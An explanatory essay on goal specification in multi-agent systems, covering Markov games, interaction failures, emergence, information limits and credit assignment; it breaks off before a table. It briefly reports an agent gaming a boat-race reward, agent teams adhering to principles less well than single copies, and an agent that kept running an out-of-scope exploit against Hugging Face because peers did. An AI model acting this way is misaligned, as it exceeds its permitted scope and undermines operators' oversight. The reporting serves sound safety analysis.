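# Specifying goals for multi-agent systems whose results depend on how the agents interact

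## What it means to give a goal to many agents at once

A multi-agent system is a group of programs, robots or people that act in the same environment and affect one another's results. Examples include robots that share warehouse aisles, the cars of a robotaxi fleet, and software agents that split a programming job. The people who build such a system usually want a result from the group as a whole, such as shipped parcels, transported passengers or a working program, but they can only program, train or instruct its members. They have to translate a goal for the group into something each member can act on.

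An *agent* is a program, robot or person that observes part of a situation and chooses actions. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. *Joint behaviour* is what all the agents do together. The *team objective* is the measure or condition by which the designer judges the whole system, and an *individual objective* is the measure, rule or instruction that one agent receives. In a warehouse, the team objective might be the number of parcels dispatched per hour without injuries, while each robot receives a small penalty for every second its own delivery takes and a larger one for every bump. In machine learning, the individual objective is most often a *reward*, a number that the agent receives after acting and is trained to increase over time.

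The usual mathematical model for this setting is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces to Shapley (1953). At each step the world is in some state, such as the position and speed of every car on a road. Each agent gets an observation of the state, typically a partial one, since a car's cameras cannot see round corners. Each agent then picks an action, and these actions together form the joint action. The state and the joint action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward each agent receives. In the version that *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) sets out, each agent's policy is meant to maximize the expected total of its own rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.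 If every agent receives the same reward, the game is purely cooperative.

Littman (1994) pointed out in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the older single-agent model treats any other agent as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. In a Markov game, the value of one agent's next move depends on the other agents' moves, and those agents may be learning too.

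Treating a team as a single agent avoids the problem of giving a goal to many agents, and it works for small teams with good radio links. It becomes harder as the team grows. Ten robots with five possible moves each have 5¹⁰ joint actions, nearly ten million, at every step, and a central controller also needs to know what all ten robots see.

### Why the goal stays rough

The definition of a Markov game doesn't specify which rewards to use. The designer normally starts from a *rough goal*, a statement of what is wanted that leaves open how to settle conflicts, trade-offs and unforeseen cases. Economists and lawyers have long studied the human version of this problem as incomplete contracting, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) applied their analysis to machines in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. The ideal contract would fix what the hired party receives for every action in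 every state of the world, but nobody can write one. The paper's example is an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200, which looks complete but doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane wipes out the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see mis-stated rewards the same way, as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

A goal may be specified only roughly for three reasons, which call for different remedies. The designer may not know what is wanted in every case, may know it but be unable to write it down, or may not foresee the case at all. *Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2019), a position paper on engineering autonomous machines, gives good examples of each.

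A goal can be hard to specify because nobody yet knows what it should be. Much of their argument relies on the example of a driverless vehicle that carries goods around a factory yard. Suppose it has a critical and expensive delivery to make and a safety problem arises on the way. They doubt that any stakeholder could prescribe in advance what it should do, and they note that courts debate at length whether one decision by one person in one situation was negligent. Users also have wishes that they cannot state until they see a prototype that violates them. More careful drafting won't help in these cases because there is nothing definite to write down yet.

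People also have firm wishes that they cannot put into words a machine could use. An employer who wants to replace a cleaner with a robot could write a specification (any explicit statement of required behaviour) that lists actions, such as where and how to sweep, or kinds of dirt to remove, or that describes how the floors and shelves should look afterwards. A list of actions fails when somebody moves the sofa, while a description of the result leaves open whether the robot may unplug the freezer to get at the dust behind it. Human cleaners settle such things without thinking, which is why no one has written them down.

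The unforeseen cases are the easiest to recognise, but only after they happen. For example, the yard vehicle may repeat its route so precisely that it wears a track into the grass. Nobody forbade this because they hadn't imagined such accurate driving.

Harel and colleagues are more pessimistic about specifying several goals at once than one. Even for a single given situation, and even in ordinary language, they call it "often close to impossible" to state how the machine should balance the goals. In 2019 they proposed weights, priorities, negotiation between the components responsible for different goals, and software tools that would break a system-wide goal down into goals for individual agents, all of which still had to be developed. They argue from examples rather than measurements, so their work doesn't show how often a rough goal leads to trouble. But the examples make it hard to believe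 that better drafting alone would remove the problem. A more recent paper on language models, *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025), also treats complete specification as infeasible in practice.

Leaving a goal rough can be a deliberate choice. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that parties to a contract sometimes leave a gap because they expect to know more later, and that a designer of rewards can sensibly do the same. The risk is that the system will run with the gap still in it.

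Adding more agents makes each of these difficulties worse, because the cases a designer would have to evaluate, describe and foresee now include whatever the other agents might be doing.

### Two cars at a narrow passage

Two self-driving cars approach a stretch of road from opposite ends, and the road is wide enough for only one. Their designer has instructed both to make progress and never collide. Each car must choose to enter or wait, with no signal from the other. If both enter, they brake in time but lose a good while backing out. If both wait, neither moves until somebody intervenes. The table lists invented delays in minutes, with car A's first.

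| | Car B enters | Car B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Car A enters** | 20 and 20 | 0 and 1 |
| **Car A waits** | 1 and 0 | 5 and 5 |

The instruction does not specify which car yields. Two of the four outcomes are equally good, with a total of one minute lost between the cars. But each requires the cars to do different things, and the instruction gives both cars the same thing to do.

Replacing a verbal goal with a numerical one doesn't settle which car should yield. Suppose the team objective is to minimise total delay, which is 1 if one car enters while the other waits, 10 if both wait and 40 if both enter. This objective is exact, but the two best outcomes tie. Giving each car its own delay to minimise doesn't help much either, because a car should enter if the other waits and wait if the other enters, and it has to choose without knowing what the other will do.

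The cars could decide at random whether to enter. If each enters with probability p, independently of the other, the average delay per car in minutes is 20p² + p(1 − p) + 5(1 − p)², which simplifies to 24p² − 9p + 5. The delay is shortest when p is 3/16, at about 4.2 minutes. So two identical cars that follow identical rules, and have nothing to tell them apart, lose on average more than eight minutes between them at a passage where they should lose only one. Better software of the same kind cannot shorten this delay, because the calculation already uses the best possible p.

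The cars lack a *convention*, a shared rule for who does what when several rules would work as long as everyone followed the same one. "The car going uphill goes first" would work, and so would "the car with the lower registration number goes first", provided each car can read the other's plate. The most natural-sounding rule, "first to arrive goes first", is more fragile because each car judges arrival from its own sensors, and if both conclude that they were first, both enter.

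Agents' conventions also have to match, because two sound conventions can clash, as when some drivers keep left and others keep right. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested a similar clash using two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, as drivers who must make way for an emergency vehicle. They trained one copy on the American practice of pulling over to the right and the other on an Indian rule of yielding to the left. A second model described each scene to both. The pair failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations before this extra training and in 31 of 40 after it, which shows that teaching each driver its own rules properly can make the pair perform worse. The researchers built in the clash deliberately, so the result doesn't measure how often real systems would disagree like this.

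If both cars wait, I count the delay as five minutes each, assuming that a dispatcher or an annoyed passenger ends the standoff. Without that intervention, it might never end. Two cars that wait forever never collide, so they satisfy the safety half of their instruction. They fail to make progress, but because the designer set no deadline, an inspector could not prove at any particular moment that progress will never come.

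### What kind of failure this is

In reward hacking, an agent collects reward in a way its designer never intended. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a boat-racing game in which an OpenAI system learned to circle around targets that earned points and never finished the race. This is a *specification failure*, in which an agent satisfies the goal as written but produces an unwanted result. It can happen with only one agent, so it would fall outside the survey by Hammond and colleagues, which excludes any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single system.

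Neither car at the passage has found a loophole. Test either of them alone and it drives straight through with no delay at all. The standoff is an *interaction failure*, a failure of the whole that appears only when agents act together and that testing each one alone would miss; *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) likewise describes hazards that are entirely absent when the agents operate individually. (The formal account of how this happens needs some game theory, and comes next.)

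The cars' owners don't disagree about what they want, either. Hammond and colleagues use *miscoordination* for agents that share a goal and fail anyway, and *conflict* for agents that fail to cooperate because their goals differ. Strictly speaking, our two cars have a small conflict, since each would rather lose nothing than lose a minute. But that minute is trivial beside the 5 or 20 that both lose if they fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues make the same judgement about two autonomous vehicles on one road, whose shared interest in avoiding a crash far outweighs anything either could gain by risky overtaking.

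Disagreement among people can be much deeper than this. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) sort cases by how many people and how many AI systems are involved. If several people share one system and disagree about what it is for, they have to settle what they want before anyone can specify it. For example, a family might share one car, with half of them wanting speed and half wanting comfort. This is a different problem from getting several agents to deliver what everybody already wants.

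### Who controls which agents

How much a designer can do about the narrow passage depends on who controls the cars.

Specifying goals is easier when one designer controls every agent, as when a company runs all the robots in its own warehouse. Critch and Krueger call this single/multi delegation, and they count a well-organised institution as a single person. Hammond and colleagues list reasons to use several agents in this case: parts of the task may have to happen in different places at once, a single controller might face an intractable problem, or the owner may want the other agents to carry on if one breaks. The designer can specify nearly everything about the agents, including what each one senses, what it may transmit, its individual objective, its policy if necessary, and the conventions they all follow. For example, the rule "lower serial number goes first" settles which of two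 robots uses a passage first. It is still hard to work out what each robot should aim at so that their combined behaviour produces the right result, and dividing a team score among the members is a subject in itself.

When the same cars drive on a public street, the designer controls only some of the agents. Researchers study a cooperative version of this problem as *ad hoc teamwork*, which *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) defines as cooperating on the fly with others without joint training or an agreed protocol. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists the assumptions: no coordination beforehand, no control over the teammates, and teammates who do collaborate. Most of this work concerns a single newcomer, but *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) extends it to a designer who places several agents among strangers, which is closer to the case of a fleet.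 *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) studies the same question in language-model agents that must adapt to one another in ordinary language.

When agents have to work with others that their designer doesn't control, the designer can still judge the joint behaviour by a team objective, but can influence it only through their own agents. For example, a designer of self-driving cars can specify how the cars respond to other vehicles, but can't impose a convention on the human driver of a van at the other end of a narrow passage. The car has to work out which custom the driver is following, since a flash of the headlights means "after you" in some places and "I'm coming through" in others. It is also less safe to assume that teammates are collaborative on a road than in a rescue team, because the van driver isn't on anyone's team and is just trying to get home.

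In the remaining situation, many designers each control their own agents. This is like the street full of strangers, except that the strangers' cars now have engineers who watch what your cars do and change theirs in response. Suppose one firm notices that its rival's cars always wait at narrow passages. It can save its passengers a few minutes by telling its own cars always to enter. If the rival reasons the same way in the same month, cars from the two fleets start meeting nose to nose, with a delay of 20 minutes each. Each firm can completely specify its own agents, but no one can specify the joint behaviour unless the firms agree on a standard or a road authority imposes one. Critch and Krueger give the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as an example of what can happen without such coordination, and attribute it to the trading algorithms of competing parties.

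A single robotaxi company can be in all of these situations on the same day: with only its own cars in the depot, among human drivers on the road, and near a competitor's fleet. A system's situation can also change over time. Critch and Krueger argue that once a powerful AI system works, its makers have reason to sell copies and other groups have reason to reproduce it, which leads to more systems and more owners. If they are right, a convention designed for a closed fleet will eventually have to work among cars built without it.

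## When every agent meets its goal and the system still fails

An exact definition of interaction failure has to include both that each agent would pass a separate test and that the agents' joint behaviour goes wrong, as with the two cars at the narrow passage.

Suppose a system has N agents with policies π₁, …, π_N. The designer judges the whole system by a specification F*, which any joint behaviour either satisfies or violates, and gives each agent i its own specification Fᵢ. An interaction failure occurs when every policy πᵢ satisfies Fᵢ when tested alone, but the agents violate F* when they run together.

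For example, suppose three robots charge from a circuit that trips above 10 kilowatts, and the designer requires each robot to draw at most 4. If all three charge at full rate together, they draw 12 kilowatts and the circuit trips. The global specification F* is "the total stays at or below 10" and each individual specification Fᵢ is "draw at most 4", so every Fᵢ holds while F* fails.

### How one goal becomes many

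Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, trace such failures to two approximations. In their model, a designer wants a certain global behaviour, which the specification F* describes correctly, but nobody can tell from F* what a single agent should do. The designer can simulate what a set of actions leads to, but usually cannot work backwards from the result to the right action for each agent, and the agents often see only their own surroundings. So the designer replaces F* with the conjunction F₁ ∧ F₂ ∧ … ∧ F_N, which holds when every agent satisfies its own specification. In practice this means choosing what each agent observes, what it can do and what earns it a reward.

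Splitting the goal is an approximation, and so is turning each Fᵢ into a policy. Whether programmers write the policy or a learning algorithm finds it, the result typically satisfies Fᵢ only most of the time, or only under certain conditions. Small lapses add up across a group, so if ten agents each satisfy their specifications 99% of the time, and their lapses are independent, all ten do so at once only about 90% of the time.

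The right fix depends on which approximation caused the failure. More training brings a policy closer to its Fᵢ, but it wouldn't help the charging robots, which already stay within their limits. Lowering each robot's limit to 3 kilowatts would help, because the conjunction would then guarantee F*, but a robot with a flat battery would charge slowly even when the other two weren't charging. No set of fixed limits allows exactly the combinations of charging rates that the circuit can carry.

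Altmann and colleagues call the result *emergent*, and they state the condition in two ways. In general, a property F is emergent when

F(π₁ ⊗ … ⊗ π_N) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ … ∧ F(π_N),

where ⊗ stands for running the policies together. In words, checking the whole gives a different answer from checking the members one at a time. This inequality also covers happy surprises, in which a group succeeds although some of its members would fail alone. For their safety argument they need only the bad direction: the system satisfies all the individual specifications but no longer satisfies F*, which can happen because the conjunction and F* are not the same thing.

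Altmann and colleagues also borrow a scale of four types of emergence from Fromm. In simple or nominal emergence (type I), influence runs only from the parts to the whole, as when moving molecules produce the pressure of a gas. Weak emergence (type II) adds simple feedback from the whole to the parts, as in the foraging of an ant colony or a stock-market bubble. Multiple emergence (type III) involves many kinds of feedback, and examples include cooperation in social games and catastrophes in natural systems. Strong emergence (type IV) covers only events like the origin of life or of culture. They concentrate on type III because, unlike types I and II, it isn't predictable in principle.

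That choice fits poorly with their own experiments, whose failures anyone could predict by counting squares on a map. Requiring unpredictability seems to be a mistake, because an interaction failure can be obvious to someone who looks at all the agents together and still not show up in any test of a single agent. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) makes a more practical distinction between surprises that come from one agent using its tools and surprises that come from agents communicating with, imitating and influencing one another.

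### A chase and a deadlock

Altmann and colleagues ran their experiments in gridworlds, simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. An agent loses 1 point for every step and gains 50 for reaching a target. The global goal is to collect the targets in as few steps as possible.

The researchers tried two kinds of agent. A planning agent uses a greedy method to compute a short route past all the targets. A learning agent trains by reinforcement learning and observes only its own position and the nearest target's. Neither kind considers the other agent when working out its behaviour, and the two agents meet only in the evaluation. The researchers compare this to a factory that buys machines from different vendors.

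In the coin task, coins lie along a quarter circle, and the left-hand agent is equally far from the top-left and bottom-right coins. If it goes for the bottom-right coin, the other agent is closer and gets there first. The same thing happens at each coin after that. In the five-coin example, the other agent collected every coin in 20 steps and the left-hand agent collected none. When the researchers then scattered between 2 and 12 coins at random along the quarter circle, both kinds of agent showed the unwanted behaviour in 15 of 20 layouts.

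The fix for the planning agents sets the cost of a step in row y to 0.55 + 0.05y instead of 1, which breaks the tie and sends the left-hand agent upwards. The learning agents needed a different fix because the fault lay in how they chose their nearest target. If the other agent stands on the path to a coin, the new rule adds the distance to that agent to the distance to the coin. In the example, this added four steps to the bottom-right coin's distance, so the left-hand agent went up and took two coins while the other took three. Over the random layouts, the fixes saved at least four steps on average. They can still fail when both agents head for the same coin along paths that cross only just before it, because the correction then comes too late.

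The two-room task ends worse, with neither agent reaching its target. Each agent has to get to a target in the other's room through a single door, and both start the same distance from the door. They arrive together, neither can pass, and they stay there until the program stops at its 30-step limit.

To get the planning agents through the door, the researchers distorted the step costs across the whole map, so that the right-hand agent's lowest-cost route curved around the middle of its room and reached the door later. Both agents then reached their targets after 16.8 steps on average. For the learning agents, the researchers instead gave the left-hand agent an extra target to visit first, which took two extra steps, and the pair finished in 13 steps.

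Game theory helps explain why these repairs work. An agent's *best response* is the policy that earns it the most, given what the others do, and a *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest. The blocked agents are not in equilibrium, because if one of them stepped aside it would lose a few points and gain 50. But agents that prepare in isolation have no reason to end up in an equilibrium together, and this map has at least two, one in which the left-hand agent yields and one in which the right-hand agent does. Altmann and colleagues picked one by hand each time, in effect building a convention about who yields into the points agents lose for crossing the floor.

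Someone or something has to choose, because identical agents have as much trouble choosing as the identical cars at the narrow passage. Zhang (2026) points out in *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* that even a shared random number doesn't separate such agents by itself, because they all see the same value.

The numbers from these experiments deserve some caution. In the coin task, one of the ten training runs did not converge, and the researchers excluded it. In the two-room task, only six of ten converged. More importantly, the agents were designed to ignore each other, so their collisions are unsurprising, and a pair that trained together might have learned to take turns. The figure of 15 in 20 applies to this arrangement of coins and can't be used to estimate how common such failures are elsewhere.

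The blocked agents' failure is also easier to find than the charging robots', because it will show in an individual agent's log. In the joint run, a blocked agent never reaches its target, so it fails even its own specification. A charging robot satisfies its specification the whole time, so its log shows no failure even on the day the circuit trips.

### Whether there is a correct goal to fall short of

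All of this assumes that F* is correct. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that designers rarely have a perfect specification, and that writing one down is itself an approximation, made before the other two. They leave the study of errors in that step to other fields.

The two-room task doesn't have this problem, since a permanent deadlock is bad on any reading of the goal. The coin task has it slightly, because we can't say whether a run met the goal of "as few steps as possible" until someone names a number of steps. The 20-step chase collected all the coins, but an owner who pays for both robots' electricity would call it a failure, while an owner who only needs the coins by step 25 might not notice a problem.

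Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, disputes the assumption more broadly. Even if people agreed on a goal and managed to state it, the goal would still change, partly because AI systems can change the preferences by which people later judge them. Großmann writes about human values in general, and concedes that narrow, well-specified objectives can be achieved under restricted conditions. The objectives in the circuit and door examples are of that sort, but the goal of a fleet in city traffic is only partly so.

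Großmann also warns against inferring intention from the outcome. If nobody fixed beforehand what the system was supposed to do, people can later describe almost any harm as unintended, and calling the system "misaligned" explains nothing. Negligence law avoids this by judging an action on what was knowable at the time.

A designer with a rough goal could similarly write down several acceptable readings of F* before the system runs and check the joint behaviour against each. A deadlock violates all of them, and the chase violates some. Under the model of Altmann and colleagues, gross failures then still clearly count as failures, while trade-offs that the designer left open remain undecided, as they should.

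### When no policy could be right

The gridworld agents failed because they had no information about each other. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) asks when agents must fail no matter how well they reason.

Let x be the true state of the world, C(x) the set of actions that are valid in it, and Ω(x) what the decision maker observes. Several states can produce the same observation y. Heng proves that a policy which always picks a valid action exists exactly when, for every observation y, all the states that could lie behind it have at least one valid action in common:

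⋂ C(x) ≠ ∅, taken over all x with Ω(x) = y.

A deterministic policy gives one action per observation, so that action must be valid in every state that produces the observation. Conversely, if for every observation the states that produce it share a valid action, the policy can choose that action. If k states produce the same observation and no two of them share a valid action, a policy that chooses at random has at most a 1/k chance of being right in the worst case, or 10% for ten states.

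The theorem also applies to teams. If agents only exchange messages based on what they have already seen, they cannot distinguish two states that their combined observations do not distinguish. The team will be wrong in one of those states even if each agent has drawn the most sensible conclusion from its own information.

A single agent with the same gap in its information fails too, though, so this is not strictly an interaction failure. Heng acknowledges older versions of the idea in reinforcement learning and distributed computing. Heng also describes a failure that only teams can have, in which pieces that pass every local check do not fit together. For example, one pair of agents checks that A equals B, another that B equals C, and a third that A differs from C. Any two of these conditions can hold at once, but all three cannot.

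Translations can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a designer records a beam as 1 metre, a fabricator converts 1,000 millimetres to inches by dividing by 25 instead of 25.4, and an estimator converts the result back to metres. Each conversion looks plausible, but the recorded length is now 1.016 metres. Drawing on database theory, Heng says that checking each pair of neighbours is enough if the pattern of who shares information with whom forms a tree, but can miss contradictions if the pattern contains a loop.

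A shared budget can fail even more simply. If two agents share a budget of 10, each may see that nothing has been spent and spend 6, for a total of 12. Heng suggests either having one component track the total and refuse any spending that would exceed the budget, or dividing the budget into quotas, as with the 3-kilowatt limits above.

### Ten studies of missing information and missing owners

Heng tested the budget claim on TeamBench, a benchmark that divides a task between a planner, an executor and a verifier. All three roles ran on the same language model, gpt-6-sol, and each team was allowed 20 command runs in total. In five trials, ordinary teams used between 57 and 72. When Heng showed the agents a live count, the median fell from 70 to 29, but four of five teams still exceeded the limit. When the software around the agents kept the count and refused the twenty-first run, all five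 teams stayed within the limit. Fixed quotas of 14 runs for the executor and 6 for the verifier worked just as well.

So knowing the total did not make the agents keep to it. Over three TeamBench tasks, teams with the enforced limits and checks met every requirement in only 2 of 15 runs, and ordinary teams did so in none. In an earlier round of 27 runs, the guard made no difference because it counted a different quantity from the one the benchmark scored.

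Another study, by Heng, tested whether more reasoning can replace missing information. The model read a log of 60 changes to a shared setting and had to name the current version. With every event visible, it solved 40 of 40 tasks. Heng then hid the last event, which left three possible answers, so a guess would be right about 13 times in 40. The model got 12, 17 and 14 right at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Adding a verifier gave 13 of 40, and a majority vote over five attempts gave 13 of 39. Adding one sentence that named the current version brought the score back to 40. Two Claude models from Anthropic also failed to beat chance on a fresh set of 80 tasks with the event hidden. In 76 of the 80, the smaller one named the version from before the hidden event, as if that event had changed nothing.

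This is a clean demonstration of something the theorem already guarantees. It would have been alarming if the model had done better.

The studies of split views are more informative because they include a natural failure rate. Heng examined public results from programs that match terms between seven vocabularies for describing academic conferences, two vocabularies at a time. In 23 of 45 networks of these matches, a chain of "same as" links equated two distinct terms from one vocabulary, although no single pair of vocabularies showed a conflict. Heng then gave language-model agents 40 tasks built from conflicts like these. When a separate agent call handled each pair of vocabularies, hidden conflicts remained in 9 tasks, and checking each pair found none of them. Checking the whole network removed all nine but deleted 47 links, and average accuracy (the F1 score, which combines missed links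 and wrong ones) fell from 0.796 to 0.774. A single agent that saw everything left no conflicts. When one agent can hold the whole problem, the simplest remedy may be not to split it.

In a simulated telephone-support service, Heng secretly undid changes the agent had made. Agents with ordinary policy checks treated the job as finished and scored 0.07 out of 1 on average. When the surrounding software checked for such reversals and sent one notice, the agents repeated the change and scored 1.00 in all 15 episodes.

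The other five studies involve no new runs with language models.

| Material | Result |
|---|---|
| Published TeamBench runs by six models | Removing the planner or the verifier lowers the pass rate by 11 to 14 points, but the full team does not significantly beat one fully informed agent |
| Eight synthetic data pipelines with an outdated source | Local checks accept outdated results in 8 of 8 cases, and checks that trace each result to its source accept none |
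| Equations for designing a supersonic jet | Heng's method and a standard solver both reach agreement in 86 of 86 cases, with the same amount of work |
| 1,800 networks of translations, many with a planted error | Pairwise checks catch none of the errors that exist only around a loop, and a full loop check catches all of them |
| 200 simulated purchasing projects with changing rules | A method that selects which facts to track approves nothing invalid, at 28% of the cost of tracking everything |

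Heng predicted the tie in the jet design because the standard solver already tracks everything that matters there. This counts in the theory's favour, since a theory that predicted improvement everywhere would be hard to refute. However, the agent experiments are small, with five trials per condition in the budget study, and most use one model. Heng also hid the events and undid the changes deliberately, so those studies measure the effects of such a fault, not how often it occurs.

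Heng's condition also doesn't cover the deadlock at the door. If both gridworld agents can see the whole map, every state has a valid joint action in which one goes and the other waits. The condition is then met, but two identical agents can still block each other because nothing determines which one goes. Heng leaves this problem to a companion paper about teams that know enough but still fail to decide.

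### Agents that work against each other

The agents so far have all been on the same side. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) classifies failures that can also involve rivals and attackers. It defines a multi-agent failure as a case where an agent that can do well in some situations behaves in a way that harms its own outcome, because of what other agents do. The system as a whole need not fail. The agents in this account pursue a metric, such as a price or a rating, that imperfectly represents their actual goal, and they rely on simplified models of one another.

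*Accidental steering* happens when several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate, and in which that agent's metric no longer serves its goal. Manheim's example is a pair of pricing programs on Amazon that drove the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars. Each program set its price by a simple fixed rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one always charges 1.3 times its rival's price and the other 0.99 times. Each round then raises both prices by about 29%, without limit. Either program would be harmless against a seller with a fixed price.

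Agents can also clash when their goals are compatible, which Manheim calls *coordination failure*. For example, scientists who compete for a fixed pool of grants may all benefit from one another's research. But writing applications takes time away from research, sometimes enough to cause a net loss.

The remaining classes of failure require an opponent. In *adversarial optimization*, the opponent understands the victim well enough to steer it into situations that it handles badly. In "momentum ignition", for example, financial traders make trades that start a price movement, wait for others to follow, and profit from the change. *Input spoofing and filtering* means feeding the victim false evidence or hiding true evidence from it, as when sellers plant fake reviews in a rating system. In *goal co-option*, the opponent controls something the victim runs on or relies on. Researchers have shown,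 for instance, that changing a limited number of labels in a classifier's training data can badly damage its performance.

Accidental steering and coordination failure can both be interaction failures, as defined above, with nobody at fault. A designer who controls every agent can largely ignore the hostile classes of failure unless someone breaks into the system. Those classes matter again on a public road or in a market, where others control some of the agents.

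Manheim thinks these failures are to some extent unavoidable, because an agent's model of the others is always simpler than the others are, and an agent can't control perfectly what it models too simply. This is a good argument for expecting some errors, but it doesn't show that they will be large. Manheim's illustrations are toy models and anecdotes, not measurements.

### Whether aligning each agent is enough

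Much research on AI safety aims at single agents that do what people want. Some people argue that this cannot be enough once there are many of them. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. An agent is aligned if it tries to do what its designer wants, and capable if it is good at what it tries to do.
2. What an agent's action brings about depends on what other agents do.
3. Making one agent aligned and capable settles what that agent tries to do, but does not settle what the others do or how all their actions combine.
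4. So a group that consists entirely of aligned and capable agents can produce a result that none of their designers wanted.

If a system can fail even when every agent meets its goal, then getting each agent's intention right is not enough, because the agents' effect on the world also depends on how they interact. The claim is only that such failures are possible, so one good example would establish it.

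The usual objection is that agents that walk into each other at a door aren't very capable. On this view, a sufficiently capable agent would foresee the interaction and plan around it, and if it couldn't find a way through, it would at least notice the problem and ask a human.

The objection is partly a matter of definition. If every agent that fails to coordinate counts as insufficiently capable, the objection can never be wrong, and it is no help to a designer working with the agents on sale this year. Some systems are plainly competent enough to deploy but not to coordinate. Asking a human is a better suggestion. It works at a door, where a minute's delay does little harm, but not for trading programs that react faster than a person can read. Manheim notes that human oversight is already infeasible in many systems.

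Foresight also does not solve some cases. Heng's theorem covers agents that lack a deciding fact, and these agents will still be wrong even if they foresee that they may be. Identical agents at a door can foresee the deadlock perfectly, but they remain identical and so still make the same choice. When agents have different owners, foresight can make things worse. Manheim mentions fishing groups whose combined catch crosses a threshold beyond which the stock collapses. Suppose that each fleet's software faithfully serves its owner and predicts the collapse. Other fleets will take any fish that one fleet leaves, so each fleet's best response may well be to catch more now. The result can be a Nash equilibrium that ruins all of them.

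Experiments with teams of language models give the objection some support. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that teams of Claude Opus 4.1 kept to Anthropic's published principles less well than a single copy did. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed in two of three settings but stayed as wide as before in the third. They found no comparable overall gap in two OpenAI models, one of which scored low even when working alone. Better individual agents therefore made better teams in some settings but not in all.

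By contrast, *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that outcomes change dramatically when the same agents, under the same instructions, speak in a different order. Großmann cites studies like these to argue that alignment "does not compose", so designers have to establish it again for the group, and once more when the group interacts with people and institutions. But Großmann admits that none of the studies showed that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted, so the experiments don't quite test the argument, which is about perfectly aligned agents.

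It can be hard to separate an individual agent's failure from the group's. When OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, for example, one of them noted that the exploit was outside its intended scope and carried on anyway. Großmann quotes its reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it". The agent may have been badly aligned all along, or it might have stopped if it had been alone. Testing it by itself might not have shown which explanation was right.

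One can accept the conclusion and still deny that it needs a new name. Predicting other agents is a skill, so it could count as part of capability, and willingness to cooperate could count as part of what the agent is trying to do. The choice of label matters little to a designer, because somebody still has to test the agents together and decide which ones yield.

The reverse case, in which a system works well even though its members are unreliable, deserves as much attention. Companies and courts don't assume that their members are reliable, so they divide duties and use cross-checks to get decent results. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) proposes the same for AI agents, with controls on what information each agent can see, and claims to get reliable group behaviour from individually unreliable agents. In the notation of Altmann and colleagues, this is the desirable case of the inequality,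 where the whole satisfies a specification that some of its parts would fail.

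## Dividing a team score into individual rewards

Altmann and colleagues fixed their gridworld agents by hand, changing step costs until the two stopped getting in each other's way. A more systematic method is available when the designer can write the team objective as a number, G, such as parcels dispatched per hour. Each agent will learn by trial and error to increase its own reward, so the designer needs rewards that make G high once the agents have become good at earning them. Researchers call this problem *credit assignment* because it involves working out how much of the team's result to credit to each agent.

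David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed much of the theory at NASA's Ames Research Center. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999) they had in mind satellites, communication networks and power grids, where no central controller can run everything. They compare the designer with a legislator, whose antitrust laws have to work on companies that already want profits. The designer of a software agent chooses the agent's goals, and so doesn't need auctions or similar devices to make it reveal its preferences honestly. This holds only for agents that the designer controls.

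### Two properties of a good reward

A set of rewards is *factored* if a change by one agent, with everyone else's actions held fixed, raises that agent's reward exactly when it raises G. The definition comes from Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*. Write z for the joint action, z′ for a joint action in which only agent i's part differs, and gᵢ for agent i's reward. The rewards are factored if, for every agent and every such pair,

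gᵢ(z) ≥ gᵢ(z′) if and only if G(z) ≥ G(z′).

Under factored rewards, no agent can gain by doing something that hurts the team. But an agent also has to learn which actions raise its reward, and its ability to do so depends on *learnability*, which is how strongly the reward responds to the agent's own action compared with everyone else's. Wolpert and colleagues measure learnability as the effect of a small change in the agent's own state divided by the effect of a small change in the others' states.

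The simplest choice is to give every agent G as its reward. This is factored by definition, since the two sides of the condition are the same. But learnability is poor in a large team, because every other agent's choices also affect the agent's reward. If 168 agents each add 1 to G or subtract 1 from it every week, more or less at random, the choices of the other 167 typically shift G by about 13, the square root of 167, while the agent's own choice makes a difference of 2. An agent that tries both actions equally often would need about 670 weeks to separate the better one from the other by two standard errors, and an agent in a team twice as large would need twice as long.

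In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer compare this with paying employees in stock options. Options tie each employee's pay to the company's success, but they usually work better in small firms because hardly anyone in a large firm can see how their own work affected the share price.

### The seventh visitor

A problem about a crowded bar shows what is wrong with the obvious alternative of dividing G equally. The economist Brian Arthur published the original version in 1994. In the version that Wolpert and colleagues use, each agent picks one of seven nights to visit a bar, and a night with y visitors is worth y·exp(−y/6) to the group. This value peaks at six visitors because the bar is dull when nearly empty and unpleasant when packed. G is the sum of these values over the seven nights.

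The table gives a night's value, each visitor's equal share, and how much the last visitor changed the value.

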